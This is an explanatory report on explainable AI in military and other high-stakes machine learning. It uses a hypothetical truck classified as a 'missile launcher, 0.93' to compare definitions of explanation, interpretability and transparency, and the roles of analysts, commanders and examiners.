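# What Counts as an Explanation in Defence and Other High-Stakes Machine Learning

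## Why armed forces ask machine learning systems for explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to give people usable explanations of a program's outputs. An explanation, in the broadest sense, is information a system gives about the cause of, or reason for, an output. Hospitals, banks, courts and regulators want such information, and armed forces have paid for much of the research. Armed forces use machine learning to find vehicles in aerial imagery, sort intercepted messages and propose targets, and someone then has to decide, sometimes within minutes, whether to act on the result.

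Military use of machine learning is no longer experimental. More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, a US military platform for analysing data, according to a Pentagon official quoted in September in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported the same month that the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems.

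### From a picture to a score

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. An algorithm sets the weights using examples with known answers, such as aerial photographs that people have labelled by vehicle type. Engineers run each photograph through the function and measure the error, and the algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many passes, the engineers freeze the weights, and the result is the trained model.

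A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units. For a photograph, the input is a list of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero: output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The next layer does the same to the outputs of the layer before. The last layer produces one number for each label on a fixed list. A formula called softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by the total, which gives scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.

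In a hypothetical case, a drone photographs a truck parked beside a road. The last layer of a classifier, a model that assigns labels, outputs a score for each of its three possible labels: 4.0 for "missile launcher", 1.2 for "fuel truck" and −0.2 for "cargo truck". Softmax converts these scores to 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01. An analyst sees a box around the truck labelled "missile launcher, 0.93" and passes the finding to a commander, who must decide whether to strike.

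Softmax guarantees only that the scores add up to 1, so a score of 0.93 may not mean a 93% chance that the truck is a launcher. Whether it does depends largely on how closely the day's pictures resemble the training pictures. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a test in which the data changed. An experimental US Air Force program had first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", though its confidence implied that it was right 90 percent of the time. These are his round figures for one trial, so the exact gap means little, but an analyst could not have told from the screen that there was a gap.

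### Why reading the weights does not help

Anyone with the file of a classifier's weights can print them and, with enough patience, redo the arithmetic for the truck by hand, but the weights are hard to interpret. An image classifier of the mid-2010s commonly had tens of millions of them, and no single weight stands for a launch tube or a wheel. Each one contributes to the recognition of many unrelated things, and its effect on the score depends on the values of many others. Researchers have connected some groups of units with recognisable concepts, but these account for only part of what a large network computes.

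A model is opaque when people cannot follow its workings even if they can inspect them. Opacity differs from secrecy, since a manufacturer could publish every weight without helping an analyst understand the model.

What would the analyst want to know instead? Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, drew up a list of users' questions for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. They illustrated it with a picture that a network labels a cat, also with a score of 0.93. Put to the truck, their questions become:

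- Why a missile launcher?
- Why not a fuel truck?
- When does the classifier get trucks right, and when does it fail: in snow, under netting, from directly overhead?
- When can I trust it?
- How do I correct it when it is wrong?

The questions "Why a launcher?" and "why not a fuel truck?" concern this one photograph. An answer might mention a long tube on the truck's bed, much as Gunning and Aha imagined a future system listing fur, whiskers and claws for the cat. The questions about failure and trust concern the classifier's behaviour over thousands of photographs, so details about this truck cannot answer them.

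### When programs could print their reasons

Early AI programs could answer some of these questions easily. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers built expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written if-then rules. The best-known is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on bacterial infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces one of its rules: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The programmers built the rules from a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could turn any rule into a readable sentence. MYCIN also recorded every goal it pursued and whether each rule it tried had succeeded or failed.

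Physicians could use that record to question MYCIN about its reasoning. When the program displayed the question whether an infection had begun in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then printed its current goal of finding the organism's category, the three facts it had already established, and the rule that the missing answer would complete. A second WHY brought up the larger goal of identifying the organism. Typing HOW brought up the grounds for an established fact. For the gram stain result, the program printed "You said so", with the number of the question. Because the program displayed the same rules it ran, its explanations were unlikely to misdescribe the computation.

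But this inference trace, the record of the steps from data to conclusion, often disappointed its users. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found this when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The program did not contain that reason, so it could only repeat the rule to a student who asked why. If a student asked why the program considered one hypothesis before another, the true answer was often that the programmers had entered the rules in that order. Clancey could not simply copy the missing reasons from experts, because physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct.

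The literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) traces how researchers came to recognise that an accurate replay of a program's steps may be unintelligible to the user or not what the user wanted to know. William Swartout and Johanna Moore, who worked on expert systems, called the belief that such a replay is enough the "recap as explanation" myth. The review also cites a ranking of 15 abilities that a medical diagnosis system might have, in which explaining its decisions to physicians came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth.

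Factors other than poor explanations may have kept MYCIN out of hospitals. The same review records that the wards had no computer terminals, that staff would have had to enter patient data by hand, and that a consultation took 20 minutes. Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* adds an older observation that doctors saw formal decision aids as a threat to their jobs and professional standing. Whatever the reason hospitals didn't use MYCIN, Clancey's examples establish that a trace shows which steps led to a conclusion but not why those steps are sound.

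A neural network also has a trace, the complete list of multiplications and additions that led from the pixels to 0.93, and it is as exact as MYCIN's. But people wrote MYCIN's steps as sentences about organisms and patients, whereas the network's steps are arithmetic on numbers that no one chose. The shift to learned models therefore removed the readable steps without supplying the missing justifications. Armed forces and everyone else accepted this because, as Gunning and Aha observe, the rule-based programs had proved too brittle for the complexity of the real world and the learned models performed far better.

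### What sets defence apart

Everything so far would also apply to a hospital scanner, but four things make the commander's position harder. First, a wrong label can lead to an irreversible strike that kills the people in and around the truck. Second, the truck may drive off, so there is little time for questions. Third, realistic training data are scarce. A company building self-driving cars can film more pedestrians, but *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that pictures of Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles from many angles are hard to come by, and developers increasingly fall back on artificially generated ones. Fourth, an enemy gains if the system fails. Reim (2020), in *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing*, reported that by 2020 the Pentagon was worried that opponents could make software detect targets that did not exist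 or ignore ones that did. One way to do this is with an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong.

Preece and Cerutti (2019) give a similar list in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, work funded by the US Army and the UK Ministry of Defence. They name fast-changing situations, little real training data, noisy and incomplete inputs, and adversaries who try to defeat algorithms. They also caution that none of these conditions is unique to the military, since other government bodies often face them too. That is true of each condition on its own, as fraud investigators deal with deception and emergency doctors work under time pressure. But few decisions outside the military involve all of these conditions and are also intended to kill someone.

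### From one classifier to a chain of models

In 2016, when DARPA was planning its explanation programme, image classifiers took one picture and returned a label from a fixed list with a score. Such classifiers are still in use, with uneven results. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven's object recognition was roughly 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software tested is now at least two years old.

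The larger change is in the military decision support around the classifier, which now includes large language models. These are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they can translate, summarise and draft plans. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the monitoring group Airwars produced with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional strike through such a system. Software intercepts a text message, and a language model translates it from a dialect the analyst cannot read. The words "launching soon" in the translation set off an emergency protocol. Other algorithms search the phone owner's contacts, posts and movements and rate him seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, just enough to classify him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating. A drone's vision software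 picks out trucks at the site only after this confirmation. Airwars criticises these systems and built the story to show them failing, but it maintains that advanced militaries already use every technology in it, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

In a chain like this, explaining why the classifier labelled a truck as it did would leave the translation and the rating unexplained. Plans drafted by software raise a further difficulty because they may come without a score. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes an officer who said that AI-generated attack plans in US Air Force tests sometimes paired an infrared-guided weapon with a target under cloud. Someone who knows the weapon can catch that mistake by reading the plan. A language model will also answer "why?" fluently, which no classifier of 2016 could do, but fluency is not evidence that the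 answer describes what caused the output.

### The main programmes in order

- 2004: van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, carried the expert-system idea over to a US Army training simulation, because users found it increasingly hard to understand what the computer-controlled soldiers were doing.
- 2016: DARPA published its call for research on explainable AI. Under an agreement of the same year, the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence funded the research alliance to which Preece and Cerutti belonged.
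- 2017: DARPA's four-year programme began in May. The Pentagon also set up Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven Smart System, to bring machine learning into the analysis of drone video.
- 2018: DARPA's teams ran their first formal evaluations in the autumn.
- 2021: DARPA's programme reached the end of its planned four years.
- 2026: The US military was developing a tool that uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps on their own, to give commanders new target options "within seconds", as Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported in June.

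## Explanation, interpretability and transparency: the definitions compared

Suppose the analyst looking at "missile launcher, 0.93" asks the manufacturer to explain the label, and four engineers reply separately:

- One sends the network's full list of weights.
- Another sends a saliency map, a copy of the photograph in which bright colours mark the pixels that, according to some method, most affected the score. The brightest patch covers the truck's bed.
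- Another writes "it has a launch rail".
- The last attaches the three training photographs that the network places closest to this one.

Each reply meets at least one published definition of an explanation, but none meets them all. Researchers disagree about whether to judge an explanation by the mechanism that produced the output, the person who asked, the exact question or the decision that follows. An army that writes "explainable" into a contract without choosing among these four standards could receive an explanation that meets any one of them.

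### What the system gives and what the person understands

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, separate the information from its effect on the reader. They define an explanation as the information a system provides to outline "the cause and reason for a decision or output". An interpretation is the understanding of that cause which someone gains from one or more explanations. They then define three properties that come in degrees:

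- Explainability is how far a system can clarify the causes of its outputs.
- Transparency is how far a system provides information about its internal workings or structure and about its training data.
- Interpretability is how far a person gains, and can use, the information in the explanations and in whatever the system's transparency adds.

On this account, interpretability depends on both the system and the person, so nobody can measure it by examining the network alone. Publishing the weights makes the classifier more transparent to everybody, but more interpretable mainly to an engineer who can run experiments on them, and hardly more so to the analyst.

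Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, found DARPA's description of the field incomplete and proposed their own definition, which also depends on the audience. They count a model as explainable to a particular audience if it supplies reasons or details that let those people follow how it works without difficulty. "It has a launch rail" meets that standard very well, because almost anyone can follow it. But the definition doesn't require the sentence to be true, although the survey's glossary says an explanation must be both comprehensible to people and an accurate proxy for whatever made the decision.

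The survey also illustrates how inconsistently these terms are used. It first describes interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model, the degree to which the model makes sense to an observer, and treats transparency as another name for it. A few lines later it defines interpretability as an ability to explain, which is an active characteristic. Tomsett and colleagues, by contrast, define interpretability partly by what the person can do.

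### Understanding the mechanism or describing it afterwards

An older division comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which found that machine learning papers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant. It sorted the possible meanings into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how the model works. A post-hoc explanation is further information that someone extracts from a finished model, often without revealing how it works.

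Lipton divides transparency into three levels:

- A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. A short decision tree passes. A network with 25 million weights needs at least one multiplication for each, so an analyst who took ten seconds over each one would be busy for about eight years without a break.
- A model has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". The truck classifier fails here too, since no single weight stands for a launch tube.
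- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. Lipton observed that no such guarantee covered deep neural networks.

Lipton disputes the common belief that linear models are always more interpretable, which weakens the case for armies simply using them. A linear model with thousands of inputs is too big for a person to simulate. Its weights can also mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also receives data on old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A large rule list or a deep decision tree could also be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

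Lipton's definition of transparency is stricter than the one in *Interpretable to Whom?*, although Tomsett and colleagues call the two similar. Theirs depends only on how much information the system provides, whereas Lipton's requires that someone can understand the mechanism from it. If a manufacturer publishes every weight and training photograph, its system is highly transparent by Tomsett and colleagues' definition but can still be opaque by Lipton's. This report uses transparency to mean openness to inspection, so a model can be fully transparent even if nobody understands how it works.

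The saliency map, the sentence and the three photographs are all post-hoc explanations, but engineers produce them in different ways. For a common type of saliency map, they calculate how much the launcher score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and colour the pixels with the largest effect. The map holds only for this photograph; Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. To find similar photographs, engineers record the numbers that each image produces in one of the network's inner layers and search the training set for the closest matches. Two images can match closely because they share a background that the analyst does not notice.

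The sentence is the least certain of these, because a classifier that outputs three scores cannot produce text and needs a second model to do so. Lipton describes a game-playing system in which one model chose the moves and another learned to describe the first model's strategy by imitating what human players had said. Such descriptions may sound plausible and still be wrong about the first model. He adds that people also give misleading explanations. Admissions officers, for example, have attributed their choices to "leadership" or "originality" when these reasons disguised racial or gender discrimination.

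### Why accuracy figures leave a gap

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call a system interpretable if it can explain or present things to people in terms they can understand. This is close to a dictionary definition, and their account of when people need interpretability has proved more useful. They trace the need to incompleteness, meaning that the people who set the model's task left out something they care about but could not quantify.

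Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that when engineers combine several sensors to estimate a missile's location, they can calculate the uncertainty in the estimate and reason with it. Haze over the truck creates uncertainty of this kind. The Air Force trial described earlier was a case of incompleteness. The sensor's angle changed, and the program's confidence did not fall to match its accuracy. Nobody had included the new angle in training or testing, so the calculated uncertainty could not account for it.

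A case that Lipton cites shows that a model can predict well even when its training objective doesn't match its intended use. Researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it assigned a lower risk to those who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, they would have withdrawn the care that kept those patients alive. The training objective covered only the accuracy of predictions about past patients and didn't account for the effect of those predictions on treatment.

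Malware detection is a case closer to defence. *TIP* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that separated malicious programs from ordinary ones very accurately. Investigators later found that it relied mainly on the programmers' comments in the code, which malware authors omitted or wrote badly. Presumably an attacker who learned this could have evaded detection by writing good comments.

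For the truck, a saliency map that is bright over the road surface would be more useful than one that is bright over the truck's bed, because it would reveal a dependence that the accuracy figures did not show. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt some systems from needing explanations: those whose mistakes have no serious consequences, and those that people have studied and validated thoroughly in real use. Their examples include aircraft collision avoidance. A targeting classifier could in principle be exempt too, but its engineers would need test data for conditions that an enemy has strong reason to change.

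### Why a launcher rather than a fuel truck?

None of these definitions accounts for the exact question being asked. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why P happened rather than Q, even if they only ask "why P?". P, the fact, is what happened, and Q, the foil, is what the questioner expected instead.

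In Miller's example, a woman opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but not for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. Similarly, "it carries a long cylinder" explains why the classifier labelled the vehicle a launcher rather than a cargo truck, but not why it didn't label it a fuel truck, which also carries a long cylinder. "It has a launch rail" answers both questions, provided that the rail affected the scores.

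Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton whose taxonomy appears above) argued that they require only the difference between the two cases, whereas a complete answer to "why P?" requires all the causes. The truck's scores before softmax were 4.0 for launcher and 1.2 for fuel truck, so a contrastive explanation has to account for a gap of 2.8. Engineers can build a saliency map from that gap instead of from the launcher score. Wheels and a cab that raise both scores by the same amount then cancel out, and the map marks only the features that affect the two scores differently.

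The list of weights fails Miller's test even though every number in it helped to cause the output. He calls displaying a chain of causes "causal attribution" and argues that it becomes an explanation only when someone selects the few causes that matter to the questioner. Selecting them requires knowing the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind, which people often leave unspoken. An analyst who types "why?" might be asking why the output was not a fuel truck, a decoy or an empty road.

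Some philosophers reject the claim that every why-question has a foil. Miller reports Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber's view that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and then want an unbroken causal chain. Van Bouwel and Weber also distinguish three contrasts. An analyst watching drone footage might ask why this truck is a launcher rather than a fuel truck, why this truck is a launcher while the one behind it is not, or why the classifier calls it a launcher now but called it a fuel truck ten minutes ago. A map of a single photograph does not answer the second or third question, because they compare two trucks or two moments.

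Miller's evidence comes largely from everyday explanations between people, and extending it to military analysts is an assumption. He does cite user studies by Brian Lim and Anind Dey in which people often asked software "why not?", but people may still find the answers hard to use. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) note in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that users can find it easier to understand why a system did something than why it did not do something else.

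### Justifications and confidence scores

"It has a launch rail", said of the truck, justifies the classifier's label by giving a reason to think it is correct. Miller, following earlier work by Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system reached it. The same sentence can instead be an explanation of the classifier's output, in which case it is true only if the rail helped to raise the launcher score.

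A statement can justify a label without correctly explaining the model's output, and the reverse is also possible. If the truck has a rail but the score depended on tyre tracks in the mud, citing the rail justifies the label but misexplains the output. "The score depended on the tyre tracks" would explain the output correctly but be a poor justification for the label. MYCIN's replies to medical students were also poor justifications.

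An analyst who hears a justification may think she has learned how the classifier works, and so trust it on the next photograph, which shows tracks but no rail. A manufacturer may not object to that trust. Miller observes that an explainer who aims to win trust could benefit more from a less likely but more convincing account than from the true cause, whereas the listener wants to understand the decision.

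A confidence score is neither an explanation nor a justification, because the figure of 0.93 is part of the output and does not indicate what in the photograph produced it. Whether such scores match the real frequency of correct labels is a separate matter, known as calibration. Miller's review also found that people are dissatisfied with probabilities as explanations unless a cause comes with them. An analyst told that "93% of trucks that look like this are launchers" might still ask what "like this" means.

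### The four principles of the US standards agency

Phillips and colleagues wrote their report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards. Instead of putting everything they wanted into one definition, they divided it among four principles:

- Explanation: the system "delivers or contains accompanying evidence or reason(s) for outputs and/or processes".
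- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand the explanations.
- Explanation accuracy: an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output" or gives an accurate account of the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system "only operates under conditions for which it was designed" and when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

Phillips and colleagues state that a system can satisfy the explanation principle with an explanation that is incorrect, uninformative or unintelligible, so all four engineers pass. The remaining principles distinguish between their explanations. The list of weights is accurate but means nothing to the analyst. "It has a launch rail" is meaningful, but only a test of the network could show whether it is accurate.

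Explanation accuracy, which is whether the explanation reflects what the model used, is different from decision accuracy, which is whether the label is right. For example, a network may label a truck a launcher. If the truck is a launcher but the score depended on its tracks, the decision is right and "it has a launch rail" is a wrong explanation. If the truck is a fuel truck and the network responded to a pipe that resembles a rail, the decision is wrong, but a map that marks the pipe is a correct and very useful explanation.

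The principles can also conflict. A detailed explanation may be faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what caused the output, but too long for the person who has to act on it. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!". It barely explains why forecasters issued it, but it is short enough for people who must act quickly. A commander with a few minutes to decide is in a similar position, but she must also consider whether the alert she receives is false.

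The knowledge-limits principle concerns the system's operation more than its explanations, and the truck classifier violates it by design. Phillips and colleagues describe a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple and should reply that it found no bird. The truck classifier has no equivalent reply, so even for a photograph of a cow, softmax will divide a total score of 1 among launcher, fuel truck and cargo truck.

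### Measuring an explanation by the recipient's errors

All these definitions use words such as "understandable" that call for judgment. Dhurandhar and colleagues, at IBM, tried to replace that judgment with a number. Tomsett and colleagues believe this was the first formal, quantifiable definition of interpretability. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that an observer can test whether someone has understood an explanation by giving that person a task before and after it, since understanding cannot be observed directly. They compare the observer to a parent who judges a teacher by how much a child's performance changes after the lesson.

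Let e₀ be the recipient's expected error on a task before receiving the information, and e₁ the expected error afterwards. The procedure that supplies the information is δ-interpretable (δ is the Greek letter delta) if

e₁ ≤ δ × e₀.

The smallest δ that satisfies the inequality is e₁/e₀, and lower is better. If the analyst mislabels 20% of truck photographs unaided and 12% after studying saliency maps, then δ = 12/20 = 0.6. If she instead receives a persuasive but false account of what to look for, and her error rate rises to 25%, then δ = 25/20 = 1.25. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe a teacher whose δ exceeds 1 as "interpretable but bad", because the pupil learned what was taught and made more errors as a result.

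The recipient may be a person or a simple model, but it must remain the same kind of thing. A linear model, for instance, can take advice about its weights but cannot become a neural network. Dhurandhar and colleagues also calculated δ for experiments that others had run. In one, 47 students judged from symptoms whether a patient had a certain disease. Students given rules in one format were right 97% of the time, and those given another format were right 82% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, which gives δ = 3/50 = 0.06 for the first format and 18/50 = 0.36 for the second. Because the baseline is guessing rather than the students' measured accuracy before they saw the rules, both figures may overstate how much the rules helped. In a semiconductor plant, a short list of rules led an engineer to a fault in the gas flows, and the share of good wafers rose from 80% to 81%.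 That gives δ = 19/20 = 0.95, which indicates only a small improvement, although the paper considers it very valuable.

The definition has a serious flaw as a definition of explanation. Telling the analyst the right answer for every photograph reduces her error to zero, which gives the best possible score, δ = 0, but teaches her nothing about why. Dhurandhar and colleagues accept this in their general version, where the procedure may act as an oracle that supplies useful information. Their narrower version requires the information to come from a complex model, but the classifier's bare label meets that requirement. If the classifier errs on 8% of photographs and the analyst copies it every time, δ = 8/20 = 0.4, which is better than the 0.6 she achieved with saliency maps. The classifier's confidence score also qualifies, and the paper's own methods work by passing such scores from a complex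 model to a simpler one.

Researchers can remove part of the problem with a better experiment, in which every analyst gets the label but only some get the explanation. If the error is 10% with the label alone and 9% with the label and a map, then δ for the map is 0.9. Comparing the 9% with the unaided 20% would give 0.45, which includes the label's contribution. Researchers can also take the classifier away after the lesson and test the analysts on new photographs, which measures what they learned but not whether they understood any particular output. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* similarly argues that anyone who proposes an explanation method should name the task it improves and supply a model of how people will use the explanation to do better.

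None of these controls makes the explanation true of the classifier. Telling an analyst to "look for a launch rail" might reduce errors on new photographs even if the classifier had relied on tyre tracks, and so might a page from a recognition manual. A low δ is evidence that the information was useful for one task and one set of photographs. Measuring δ is a good way to test a training aid, but it doesn't show an investigator why the classifier chose this truck.

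The table applies the definitions to the four replies, with the analyst as the audience.

| Definition | List of weights | Saliency map | "It has a launch rail" | Three similar photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | Transparency | Explanation | Explanation, if about the classifier | Explanation |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Fails: not clear to her | Passes if she can read it | Passes easily | Passes if she sees the likeness |
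| Lipton | Neither simulatable nor decomposable | Post-hoc, this photograph only | Post-hoc, in words | Post-hoc, by example |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Not in understandable terms | Can expose reliance on the background | May hide such reliance | Can expose it if all three share a background |
| Miller | Causes without selection | Needs a foil | Answers "rather than a fuel truck" | Needs similar fuel trucks beside them |
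| Phillips and colleagues | Accurate, not meaningful | Meaningful to some; accuracy needs a test | Meaningful; accuracy needs a test | Meaningful; accuracy needs a test |
| Dhurandhar and colleagues | δ = 1 if she learns nothing | Depends on the experiment | Depends on the experiment | Depends on the experiment |

### How researchers use the words now

Most of these definitions are seven to ten years old, and the field has not settled on any of them. In *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed research on recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films or products. CSET found that researchers described explainability and interpretability differently from paper to paper and did not clearly separate them. Researchers also tested whether a system met its designers' specifications far more often than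 whether it worked as intended in the real world. In the truck example, the first kind of test would check that the software draws the map its formula prescribes, and the second would check whether analysts mistake fewer fuel trucks for launchers. CSET warns that safety policies may fail if researchers understand and measure such properties differently, though it leaves open whether its findings hold outside recommendation systems.

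Disagreement over these terms is probably widespread, since reviews of other fields have found much the same. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, report that authors often use interpretability, understandability and transparency as synonyms for explainability. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study with people who work on language software, most participants wanted common definitions. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds that some authors separate interpretability from explainability while others treat them as the same, often following the intuitions of their own discipline. Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, have responded by adding terms. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) defines seven, including justifiability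 and contestability, which concern whether people can defend, audit and challenge an output.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and only 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%. With roughly that error rate, the true share of papers with definitions could be several points higher or lower, but the gap between methods and definitions is too large to be the result of such errors. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% of whom did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

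Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the confusion matters, even if machine learning has often developed methods first and theory afterwards. They say that builders of neural networks could see their progress in rising accuracy, whereas researchers on explanation have no equivalent signal. The survey offers some evidence against their view, since 44% of respondents said that explanation methods had helped significantly and another 32% found them moderately helpful. But people who had found the methods useful may have been more likely to take part, and earlier work had found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

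A single agreed definition may not be the right goal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats "explanation" as an umbrella term and argues that what counts as a correct explanation depends on the information a person has asked for. It calls for researchers to turn each request into a precise problem. In one example it cites, someone wants a different output and asks for the smallest changes to the inputs that would produce it. The answer could be useful to a rejected loan applicant or to the driver of the truck. The paper concedes that no formal method can prove that a specification matches what the person wanted, so it recommends that teams from several disciplines and professions work out the needs and the specification together.

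## Who needs an explanation, and of what

Tomsett and colleagues argue that people should ask "to whom is it interpretable", because interpretability depends on the reader as well as the system. The reader's task matters too, so a claim that a system is interpretable is incomplete unless it names both a reader and a task. An analyst might read a saliency map well enough to reject one bad label, but the same map would not help her write a guide to the conditions in which the classifier fails.

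### A research alliance for coalition operations

Tomsett and colleagues developed this idea within the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA), which the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence funded from September 2016 to 2021. IBM led the consortium of universities and industrial laboratories in both countries, which had about 70 staff and 36 doctoral students, according to DAIS ITA. Its researchers studied coalition operations, in which several countries' forces fight together and share sensors, networks and software.

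Explanation was a small part of DAIS ITA's work. The alliance's *Final Report* (2021) lists more than 60 key achievements, many of them in networking and in machine learning across many devices, and puts four under "Trusted AI". It also counts 390 conference papers, 98 journal articles and 6 patents. The work was basic research, and the report rates the alliance's real-time explanation tool at technology readiness level 3 or 4 out of 9, which means laboratory work.

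Who an explanation is for matters especially in coalitions, where an American analyst may have to use a British classifier she first saw that morning. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* that people in a hastily formed coalition may have no chance to learn, through training or repeated use, where an ally's system goes wrong. Explanations would have to make up for that lack of experience.

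### Six roles

Tomsett and colleagues sort the people around a machine learning system into six roles:

- Creators own, design, train, document or maintain the system.
- Operators give the system its inputs and receive its outputs.
- Executors make the decision that the output informs.
- Decision-subjects are the people whom that decision affects.
- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data the creators used for training.
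- Examiners test, audit or investigate the system.

One person can hold several roles. A driver who uses a route-planning app is its operator, executor and decision-subject, so she has no reason to hide anything from herself. Conflicts arise when the roles fall to different people, as they do in two of these three scenarios from the paper:

| Role | Strike on a target | Loan application | Treatment advice |
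|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Staff of the allied militaries, contractors | The lender or an outside developer | A medical software company and its medical advisers |
| Operators | Military analysts | Staff who deal with customers | Medical professionals |
| Executors | The mission commander | Senior staff who set the lending rules | The patient and medical professionals |
| Decision-subjects | The target, or whoever is taken for the target | The applicant | The patient |
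| Data-subjects | Other individuals of interest and their associates | Earlier applicants | Other patients and study participants |
| Examiners | A tribunal | A financial regulator or ombudsman | A professional medical authority |

### The go or no-go order

In the military scenario, a coalition plans to kill or capture a target, and a machine learning system helps find and recognise it. The mission commander decides whether to give the order to engage, and a tribunal may later scrutinise her decision. Suppose the target is the crew of the truck labelled "missile launcher, 0.93".

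The analyst, as operator, needs to know whether she has given the system a suitable photograph and what to say if the commander questions the label. The 2020 paper by Tomsett and colleagues describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a classifier identifies an enemy vehicle and the explanation highlights its camouflage pattern. The analyst doubts the label because she knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different types of vehicle. A second vehicle then appears with a pattern that was not in the training data. An explanation could be meaningless in this case, and she needs an estimate of how unfamiliar the image is. Tomsett and colleagues admit that the example is "somewhat contrived". It also depends on the analyst knowing more about enemy camouflage than the classifier's creators did.

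The commander has to weigh the mission's success against casualties and collateral damage, and a map of influential pixels does little to help her do that. She needs to know how likely the label is to be wrong, what else the truck might be, and whether the alternative would change her order. Tomsett and colleagues think that access to the system's internal workings is unlikely to help an executor who does not also operate it.

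The commander gets her information through the analyst, so she must also judge the analyst's account of the classifier. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and found something similar. Interpretability emerged as people in different jobs compared their understanding of a model, and it helped build trust between colleagues as well as in the model. A company has more time for such conversations than a headquarters does during an operation.

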